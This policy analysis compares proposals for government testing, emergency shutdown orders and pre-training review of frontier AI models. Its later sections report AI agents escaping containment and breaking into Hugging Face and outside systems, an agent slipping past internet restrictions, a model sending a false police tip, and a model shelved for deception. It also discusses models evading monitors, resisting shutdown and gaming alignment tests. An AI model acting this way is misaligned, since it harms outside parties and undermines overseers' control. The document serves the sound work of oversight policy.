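OpenAI wants compulsory testing to wait until CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". Before then, it wants CAISI's director to report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. It also wants CAISI to have hiring rules like those of the federal semiconductor programme, access to classified computers, and staff and data from the national security agencies.

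It makes sense to wait until CAISI is ready before making testing compulsory. If Congress required it tomorrow, CAISI's present budget of $10 million a year would lead to either a queue or superficial tests. But the blueprint sets no date and names no one to decide when CAISI is ready, so Congress could postpone the requirement indefinitely by underfunding CAISI. Once the requirement took effect, a shortage of staff would still help developers, because they could release their models before CAISI finished testing them.

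Khan described the blueprint as a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model could escape human control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and OpenAI would have CAISI develop methods for the second later. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. Khan worries that Congress could replace the state laws first because that is easier, canceling California's SB 53, a frontier safety law already in force, years before CAISI could do the testing meant to replace it.

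### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the same week as OpenAI's blueprint, U.S. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It drew opposition from industry, civil-society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July the two sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

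The testing provisions changed a great deal between the two texts.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Permanent centre that evaluates models and licenses private assessors | No role |
| Money for CAISI | $300 million over three years | None |
| Who must hire a licensed assessor | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

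Gizmodo reported the funding figure of about $100 million a year, which would have given CAISI ten times its present budget, and Cybersecurity Dive described the draft's licensing system. Khan thought that even with that money, CAISI's main difficulty would be paying experts enough to keep them from joining the companies they test. Running a finished model costs much less than training one, so computing costs would be less of a problem, except for classified systems.

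Even the draft was weaker on testing than OpenAI's plan. It made evaluating American and foreign AI systems one of CAISI's duties, but a clause on assessing systems and improving their security had CAISI work from private assessors' reports, public information, and information that companies volunteered. The standards CAISI was to develop were also voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act would have private assessors do most of the checking. An official at the Commerce Department would license them after confirming they were independent of the AI industry. A very large developer would have to keep an assessor continuously engaged, with access to its records, staff and systems, and the assessor would report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any weaknesses, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were enough.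 A summary and a redacted report would have to be public within 30 days.

The bill requires no government test before release, so there is no review deadline and no queue. A developer must publish a report on each new model, including the results of its own risk assessments, but may do so on launch day. The drawback is that if a model comes out the day after an assessor's report, the next scheduled report could be six months away. To reduce this gap, the bill requires the assessor to file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and it lets Commerce order an extra assessment at any time.

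The coverage rules are close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Rep. Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". But the sponsors kept the threshold of 10^26 operations alongside the financial ones, so a rich company would not be covered if all its models stayed below it.

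Private assessors may not be the right choice. Khan pointed out that governments usually turn to them when there are too many assessments for officials to do, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. With about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up, and they would not be paid by the companies they examine. The sponsors gave assessors a reason to be careful, because one can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection and it gave no warning. But they also made assessors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

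### Liability after a catastrophe

Khan found OpenAI's combination of disclosure and liability workable for most risks, but weakest for catastrophes. Damages awarded after a biological attack cannot undo the deaths, and publishing a warning from CAISI does not stop the release. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quoted a commentator who found it unclear what should happen if tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to deploy. Under the blueprint, the developer would still decide whether to release it.

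Liability also becomes less effective as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. In a hypothetical case, a developer worth $200 billion has a model that might cause $1 trillion of damage, and a month's delay, costing $3 billion, would remove the danger.

- For society, delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.3%, since 0.3% of $1 trillion is $3 billion.
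- For the developer, which can lose at most $200 billion, delay pays only if the chance is above 1.5%.

When the risk is between 0.3% and 1.5%, a developer that follows its own financial interest releases a model that it should hold back. That range is wider if the developer expects to win in court, and OpenAI did not say what standard of care a court should apply. The range would be narrower if the developer cared about its reputation or about other people. TechTarget reported that Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release in the spring, although no law required it to. But one company's restraint is limited evidence about its competitors, particularly if they are behind and need the sales.

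The same figures show why a veto might not help. If the true chance of disaster is 0.1%, a month's delay costs $3 billion to prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. A veto therefore helps only if officials can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and no existing test of a frontier model can do that reliably. Whether people want a veto will depend on whether they think officials can at least recognise the worst cases or expect mostly false alarms.

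### The dangers of a single gatekeeper

OpenAI argued for several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper", and would let developers share models with outside testers before or during CAISI's review. Khan accepted that there is value in not placing one government censor between a company and its customers, even though removing the censor also removes the only binding way to stop a release.

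A reviewer with the power to stop a release can use it by mistake. If Anthropic's account of Fable is accurate, the government forced a product offline over a capability that weaker models already had. When a reviewer without that power makes the same mistake, the developer publishes a rebuttal and its customers keep the product. This argument applies only to false alarms. If reviewers miss a real danger, people are equally exposed whether or not the reviewers had a veto. Using several testers makes a miss less likely, but a government could do that and still keep a veto.

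Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, is a problem with or without a veto, but there is more reason to worry about it when the agency has one. Khan thought CAISI could hardly avoid hiring from the frontier developers, since few other people have the skills. Developers would also help design its measurements, and so help decide what counts as dangerous. A captured agency could understate the dangers of favored developers' models, and if it had a veto, it could also keep their competitors off the market.

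The argument about punishment is harder to assess. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models when it shut down Fable, and critics suspected a connection. But the order in effect gave officials no veto, and the Commerce Department used export law, so the episode is weaker evidence against a veto than it appears. Denying CAISI a veto would still leave export law available, so a developer that fears political punishment also needs limits on the government's other powers.

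The FRONTIER Act contains such a limit, but it also creates a new power to stop models. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only on new findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of such a risk.

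The bill is therefore no longer a pure example of review without a veto, although releases would still go ahead unless the secretary acted. Its protection against political misuse has two gaps. First, a developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing on a provisional order, but could not ask a court to lift it except by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. A shutdown as long as Fable's 18 days could end before a judge considered whether it was justified. Second, the exclusivity rule covers only actions that rest at least substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary could instead cite the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, as Lutnick's letter did.

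## The case for a government power to stop training or release

Under OpenAI's plan, the developer decides whether to release a model, even if the model does badly in government tests. Supporters of a binding power want someone outside the company to be able to stop the release.

Supporters of this power start with irreversible harms. In 1937 an American drug company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory had checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered the remaining 234 gallons, and in 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving frontier models in much the same way, cites this case as a warning about AI.

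Nobody can collect every copy of a model's weights once they are published or stolen, the way the FDA's inspectors could collect the bottles. But a developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can still switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason for a veto when the developer plans to publish the weights or cannot protect them from theft. It is also a strong reason when the model could help start a pandemic, which would continue after the model was switched off.

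Developers also have reasons to release too early. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others, and every month of testing gives competitors time to catch up. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. A binding rule would relieve some of this pressure, because a cautious developer would know that its competitors had to wait too.

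Companies can ignore advice and rewrite their own promises. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but Anthropic needed nobody's permission to make them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that the government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

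The proposals differ most in who has to act first. A slow agency keeps a model off the market if the developer needs approval, but leaves it on the market if the government has to issue an order to stop it.

### Approval regulation

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator accepts test results as showing that it is safe. *Certified Safe* adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new aircraft designs, with a hypothetical agency within the Department of Energy as the regulator. The scheme covers models that developers plan to train with more than 10^26 operations, and could also include unusual models just below that threshold.

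1. **Consultation.** The developer discusses its design with the regulator, starts negotiating a timetable, and reports how much computing it plans to use.
2. **Training plan.** The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its data, predicts the model's abilities at several points during training, and shows how it will keep the run safe and the weights secure. A board of independent experts and agency officials checks the application.
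3. **Training.** The developer tests saved versions of the model against its predictions. If the model turns out far more capable than predicted, the board can pause the run. Meanwhile the regulator writes the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
4. **Decision.** The developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document stating the conditions under which the developer may release it.
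5. **Monitoring.** The developer keeps up the required safety and security measures after release, and the regulator can order a recall.

The board makes the decision, judging each model against a list of requirements specific to that model. Such a list can be exact. In aviation, for example, the power supply must keep each emergency light bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and it imposed 32 of them on the Airbus A380. Similarly, if tests during training suggested that an AI model would be able to browse the internet on its own, a regulator might require evidence that the model obeys websites' instructions to automated visitors.

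Each project has its own timetable. Training usually takes several months, so the scheme saves time by having the government and the developer settle the release requirements while the model trains. A developer that misses its own dates may have to wait longer for final approval.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) described a version with separate licences for separate companies. Microsoft would need one for the data centre where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one to train models there and another to release them. Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, thought speed might be the most important quality in a licensing body because AI was advancing so quickly.

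### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), proposed letting the government block models without requiring approval for every release. The power would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. To be covered, a company would also need annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

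These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review.

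A government agency, which Anthropic did not name, could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed and with their safeguards working, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

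The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the problem. In extreme cases it could seek restrictions on models already in use. Developers that skip evaluations, safety frameworks or incident reports would face separate civil penalties, which would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global revenue.

Insufficient evaluation time would be an especially useful ground for a ban when a review has a deadline. A company that gave its evaluator three days before launch would risk a ban on its next model, so the evaluator would have some leverage to ask for three weeks. Anthropic did not say how much time is enough.

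Anthropic also gave the agency no deadline for acting. Developers would have to publish test results for a new model when they released it, so the agency might not see the results until that day. The power might therefore work better for withdrawing a dangerous model, or blocking the developer's next one, than for stopping a first release.

Anthropic offered several safeguards against misuse and left lawmakers to choose among them. One would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would make political interference harder, but if the evaluator missed a danger that the NSA had found, the agency might have no grounds to act. Another would require the agency to win a lawsuit before it could impose restrictions, with a fast track or provisional restrictions for imminent danger. The provisional restrictions would end after "a set period" unless a court upheld them,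 but Anthropic did not propose a length. Developers could also challenge restrictions through an expedited court review. Anthropic chose the lawsuit requirement for its separate draft bill.

### Temporary restrictions

The Center for American Progress wants any temporary restriction on a model to be subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority an administration uses, including export controls like those on Fable. But the organization proposed no standard for how dangerous a model must be to justify a restriction, no deadline for a decision and no maximum length for a restriction.

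It described two House bills, both introduced on 23 July, as early attempts to address these issues. The bills supply many of the missing details, but in very different ways.

| | FRONTIER Act | *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director |
| Standard | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A serious incident outside structured testing |
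| Deadline for officials to act | None | None |
| Length of the order | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No end date |
| Appeal to the secretary | Hearing and decision within 30 days of an application | Petition within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days |
| Appeal to a court | A federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order | The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, within 60 days of the order |
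| Highest civil penalty | $10 million a day per violation | $20 million a day |

#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could restrict particular users, uses or ways of getting access instead of banning the whole model, and the restrictions could apply only while a certain safeguard is missing. The order would have to identify the source of the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions, which would give developers more information than Anthropic said it received in June.

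A developer could still wait a long time. Suppose it receives a provisional order on day 0 and asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The secretary must decide by day 40 and can issue a final order as late as day 45. That order lasts until day 135, when the secretary can renew it on a new finding. The developer could go to court once the order was final, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. The judge would have to set a schedule within ten days of the filing.

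The developer could do better by asking for a hearing on day 0, which would get it an answer by day 30. The provisional order would then expire within seven days unless the secretary replaced it with a final one, which the developer could challenge in court. The developer could also ask the secretary to lift the order at any stage, and the secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

The bill would require private assessors to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. It sets no deadline for the secretary's response. Taking two weeks to read a referral about a real danger could do more harm than issuing a mistaken order and lifting it two weeks later.

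#### The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown orders

The AI Kill Switch Act lets the government intervene only after something has gone wrong, such as a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The government could also issue an order after unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. If a customer used a model to make a pathogen, officials probably could not issue an order until the deaths had occurred.

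The bill's exclusion of structured testing could also cause disputes about which incidents the bill covers. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trahan said in *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) that this could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation when they broke in. OpenAI could argue that the incident happened during structured testing, and the government could answer that breaking into another company was no part of the test. The bill should specify whether the exclusion covers such incidents, because developers will often discover a model's worst behaviour while testing it.

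A shutdown order would continue until the secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it. If the secretary did not answer a developer's petition within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The text does not require the developer to wait for that answer before going to court, so the developer could reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

The bill would also make large AI companies maintain the technical means to shut down their systems, so that an order could be carried out. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argued that this would speed up business, because developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, but a supporter's quote in the office's announcement is not independent evidence.

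### Stopping a model without an agreed standard

*Certified Safe* concedes that demonstrating safety may be the most troubling problem for its scheme. Aviation officials know how steeply a two-engine plane must be able to climb after take-off, but nobody has a comparable number for a frontier model. Smith wrote in early 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy, and Anthropic still called it young in June 2026.

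Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and 2% of models are dangerous. Out of 100 models, the test would flag about 12, and only about two of those would be dangerous. An agency that blocked every flagged model would therefore mostly block safe ones.

Blocking the flagged models could still be worthwhile. If each delay costs $3 billion, delaying all of them costs about $35 billion. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the delay lets its developer remove the danger, the agency prevents about $180 billion in expected harm. If the chance is only 1%, the benefit falls to $18 billion, which is less than the delays cost. So weak tests can justify blocking models over the worst dangers but are a poor basis for doing so over moderate ones.

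Supporters have two other replies. *Certified Safe* suggests that regulators could begin with broad principles and add exact tests as they gain experience. But broad principles give officials more discretion, which would make decisions harder for a developer to predict or challenge. Anthropic's framework partly avoids the problem, because three of its four grounds concern whether the developer and the evaluator did their work properly. Officials can check whether an evaluator had access to a model without agreeing on how safe the model must be.

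Under the FRONTIER Act's general standard for private assessors, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying this standard requires estimating both, and assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of a pandemic.

### The advantage to incumbents

Approval regulation would require secure data centres and months of testing, which would burden small companies more than big ones. *Certified Safe* accepts that its process might be too expensive for small or new firms, and Smith warned that badly designed rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. Anthropic is one of the companies that would benefit if licensing discouraged competitors.

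The usual reply is that the rules would exempt small firms. Training at the frontier already cost more than $100 million when *Certified Safe* was published, so any developer that reached the threshold could probably afford to comply. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt even more companies. They would not exempt every newcomer, though, because a well-funded start-up could spend $1 billion a year on research before selling anything.

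Exempting small firms also becomes riskier as training methods improve and fixed thresholds go out of date. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, had beaten it on a widely used test of knowledge. If regulators respond by lowering the threshold, they will have many more models to review, and small firms will wait in the same queue as OpenAI.

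A weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that it would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. An emergency order therefore couldn't cover a dangerous model just below the threshold unless Congress changed the law. Anthropic's framework is better on this point because it calls for a review of the coverage criteria at least once a year and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

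Emergency orders favour incumbents much less than approval regulation does, because an order burdens only the company that receives it. This is a good reason to prefer emergency orders if officials can spot the danger in time.

### Free speech

American courts are suspicious of laws that make people get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films. It held that the censor must be the one to go to court, that any ban before the court rules must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. A developer might argue that the same protections apply to a model. Judges would first have to decide whether releasing a model is speech or more like selling a tool.

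If courts treated releasing a model as speech, approval regulation would be the most legally vulnerable of these proposals, because the developer could not speak until it had proved its case. *Certified Safe* would make this worse by allowing requirements on bias and misinformation, which are close to rules about what a model may say. The Center for American Progress fears that the Trump administration could secretly demand unconstitutional control over a model's content as a condition of release.

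A narrower law would have a better chance. Officials can object to a model that writes working attack code without objecting to anyone's opinions. Anthropic's proposals that the agency sue before imposing a restriction and that officials treat equally capable models alike also fit the *Freedman* rules well.

The FRONTIER Act is more exposed because it limits challenges to provisional orders. A developer could immediately challenge the law itself as unconstitutional, but one that accepted the law and thought a particular order punished it for its political views might have to wait for a final order. Congress could fix this by letting a judge hear that claim within days.

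### Authority from Congress

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. Licensing the most capable AI models would very likely be such a power, so the Commerce Department would take a large legal risk if it tried to build an approval system from its existing powers.

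Supporters of a binding power can accept this objection and ask Congress for a statute. Both House bills would authorise emergency restrictions, but neither would authorise the approval process in *Certified Safe*. Congress would also have to choose the agency. Smith found that no existing agency was the obvious choice to handle licensing, since Commerce had experience with export controls and AI testing, while the Department of Energy had national laboratories, powerful computers and experience with nuclear secrets.

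States could act if Congress did not. Anthropic wants them to keep full authority until there is a strong federal law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring developers, on the ground of catastrophic risk, to obtain certification or other approval before release. If it passed, the federal government would have only the emergency power.

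## Whether review should begin before training or before release

The power to block a model's release cannot prevent harm that happens while the developer is still building it. A thief can copy the weights from the training computers, the developer's staff can use the model long before customers get it, and an agent can break out of a test. These are the main reasons to start a review before training. An early review could also shorten the wait before release, because officials would already have read much of the file.

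Reviewing only before release is cheaper and gives officials a finished model to test, and testing can reveal reasons not to release it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI found these problems by testing the model, and a plan written before training would hardly have revealed them.

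*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI policy in general. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Before training, officials have the most time to prevent harm but the least information about the model.

### From notice to approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that governments ask for more before training as models become more dangerous.

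1. **Notice.** The developer tells the government that it plans a frontier training run.
2. **Risk assessment.** The developer submits evidence about the model's expected abilities and risks, its security arrangements and its testing plans. Independent assessors comment on the submission or do the assessment themselves.
3. **Approval.** The developer may not start until a regulator is satisfied that the risks are low enough, as with rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

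A separate check would follow before release, when regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield also proposes that assessors test the model during the training run. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar sequence but starts with approval.

Giving notice takes a developer almost no effort and lets officials reserve staff and computers. A risk assessment takes more work, though Belfield argued that the extra burden would be small because developers already assess risks when they plan a large training run. Requiring approval is a much bigger step, because a late decision may leave expensive chips idle and the regulator has to judge a model that does not yet exist.

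Belfield expected only a few companies to make frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. That estimate now looks too low if later reinforcement learning counts as a frontier run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new run. Belfield's plan also depends on frontier training needing huge, visible data centres, and he accepted that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms removed that need.

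### Early notice and a late report in Europe

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will.

The second trigger can make notice due much earlier. Suppose a developer plans a run of 6 × 10^25 operations, spread evenly over 90 days. The run passes 10^25 on day 15, so a rule based only on crossing the threshold would require notice within two weeks, by day 29. But if managers approved the computing budget 60 days before the start, the developer already knew that the run would cross the threshold, and notice was due 46 days before training began. That is 75 days earlier than under the threshold-only rule.

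The notice does not start an approval process, and the developer can begin training without waiting for an answer. Developers give a fuller account in the model report required by the EU's code of practice, which they can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The report describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market. The code also requires lighter tests during development, at points the developer chooses.

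So the Commission could know about a model for six months and receive the main argument for its safety only around launch. The AI Office can use that time to ask questions and prepare tests, but the notification rule doesn't require it to.

Internal use also gets less attention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and EU law, applies its risk process to models OpenAI has released externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

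### Incidents during training and testing

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In September, another OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

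These accidents were not isolated. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents during training or evaluation between July and October. About half reached an outside party, including Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. An executive at the security company Mitiga, who wrote the article, puts the true number above 80, but that is his own tally, and his company benefits from concern about such attacks.

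Developers were also slow to notice these incidents or tell the victims. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about its breach. A 30-day release review could have begun and ended within either period without officials hearing about the incident from the developer.

These cases are strong evidence that a review held only just before release misses serious risks. They are weaker evidence for requiring approval of training runs, because the known faults were mostly in networks, test software and monitoring. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models were told they were in an offline simulation. A regulator reading a training plan months earlier would probably have missed this, but an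 engineer checking the machines on the day could have found it.

Several incidents also happened during safety tests, and a release review would lead to more such tests. Officials need models with reduced safeguards to test capabilities, and these models are more dangerous if they escape. Any government that demands more of these tests should therefore check the computers they run on, including its own.

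People disagree about how much accidental damage is tolerable. Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, argued that developers should run reinforcement learning only if they can guarantee that it will not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. thezvi would accept some interference if the developer could easily afford to pay for the possible damage and did pay for any that occurred. A small breach might meet thezvi's standard, but an agent that could damage much of the internet would fail both.

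### Assessing risk before a run

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. Its full title refers to "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order had directed agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

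The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can count even if it harms no outsider. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, limiting their network connections to an approved list, and assuming that they will often find and exploit mistakes in security settings.

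Developers should also make a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, evaluation or deployment, according to the National Law Review. They should begin or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want independent outsiders to assess the controls and monitoring.

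This resembles Belfield's risk assessment, except that the company's own leaders decide whether to proceed. The company doesn't have to wait for a government review, but the decision is left to people who want the model finished. The National Law Review's commentator expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a developer that ignored them might have trouble defending itself in court after an accident.

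One assessment can cover several runs. This saves work when the runs are similar, but the assessment should lapse if any run produces a much more capable model than the assessors expected.

OpenAI had endorsed a similar step before the agencies published their guidance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Safety cases are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used for nuclear plants. OpenAI calls producing them an aspiration because new abilities that emerge as models improve make the arguments harder to prove.

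OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train models to behave, contain them and monitor them. Developers should inspect training data, keep records that agents cannot alter, and have a system that automatically pauses a run when it detects danger. The research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would approve a run. thezvi would add the board and technical staff, so that approval did not rest with one level of management. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment.

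By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also concluded that frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and it acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases. In August, it had reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, while its largest planned run stayed on hold.

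OpenAI's practice therefore now goes further than its June blueprint for federal law, under which the government would test models only before public release. If the company now thinks that training needs its own safety review, there is a good argument for letting someone outside the company see that review. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's, could do this without a separate approval stage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included them among five principles for legislation and said that Anthropic had begun working with some.

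### Uncertain abilities

An early assessment can check a data centre's physical security much better than it can predict what a model will do. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human direction and people cannot stop it, is especially hard to predict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on tests of alignment (how well a model behaves as people intend), but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra also thought it was hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

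This also weakens tests before release, but a release reviewer can at least give the actual model new tasks and try to make it misbehave. An official who refuses to approve a training run because of the model's predicted abilities has only the developer's forecast and the record of earlier models.

Later reinforcement learning makes an early approval even less informative. According to the same report about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI hoped to do more reinforcement learning on Astra's base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and use it for future versions of GPT-6. A single approval of the base model's training could therefore precede both a model that OpenAI considered unfit for release and a later one that it considers safe.

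An early review is better used to set conditions for the training run. The developer would protect the weights, keep agents off the internet, test the model at set intervals and stop training if the model went far beyond the forecast. Officials can judge most of these measures before training begins, but they should give an opinion on release only after they can test the model.

### Which updates should restart a review

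The amount of further review an updated model gets should depend on what the developer changed. Reviewers would soon run out of time if they fully reviewed every update. But if they let every update through, a developer could pass review with one model and then train it into something quite different.

| Change | What officials should examine again |
|---|---|
| Lower running cost, with no intended change in behaviour | A short notice and occasional checks |
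| New filters or looser refusal rules | The safeguards |
| New tools, internet access or longer working time for an agent | What the agent can now do, and its containment |
| More reinforcement learning or fine-tuning | A short set of capability tests, then a full review if scores rise sharply |
| A new base model | Everything |
| Publication of the weights | Abilities without safeguards, because users can remove them |

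Giving an agent new tools may require no training, yet a model that could previously only suggest an attack might then be able to carry it out. A rule based only on training compute would miss this change. The EU code is broader, since developers must update the model report when they have reason to think that their argument for accepting the risk no longer holds, and further training or new tools can be such a reason. Its weakness is that the developer is the first to judge whether the argument still holds.

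A fixed test helps, provided officials compare each new version with the last one they reviewed. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks when officials review it, and a rise of 10 percentage points triggers another review. The developer then releases four updates, each adding three points. If officials compare each update with the previous release, none triggers a review, even though the fourth scores 62%, which is 12 points above the version they reviewed.

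OpenAI has built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent improvements, along with slower expert studies to check that those evaluations measure the right things. Regulators could divide their work the same way. They should also avoid restarting the whole review when a developer fixes a problem that reviewers found, because another full 30 days would discourage developers from making the fix. If reviewers ask for a stronger filter, for example, they need to test the filter and check that nothing else changed.

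### Rolling submission of drug data

Early filing could save time even if officials cannot approve a model early. In a rolling submission to the FDA, a company sends completed parts of a drug application before the rest is ready. Reviewers may start reading, but the formal review clock starts only when the application is complete.

The FDA went further for some cancer drugs with Real-Time Oncology Review, which it began in 2018. Reviewers get important trial results before the full application, so they can check the data and raise questions sooner. The first approval under the programme, for an expanded use of the breast cancer drug ribociclib, came less than a month after the company completed its submission. The FDA's usual target for a priority application of that kind is six months.

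The programme did not necessarily save five months, because the one-month figure leaves out work that reviewers did before the application was complete. Ribociclib was also already on the market for a related use, and the FDA selects promising drugs with relatively straightforward trials for the programme, so such applications might have moved quickly anyway. The case shows that the final wait can be very short when officials start early, but it can't show how much of the speed came from starting early.

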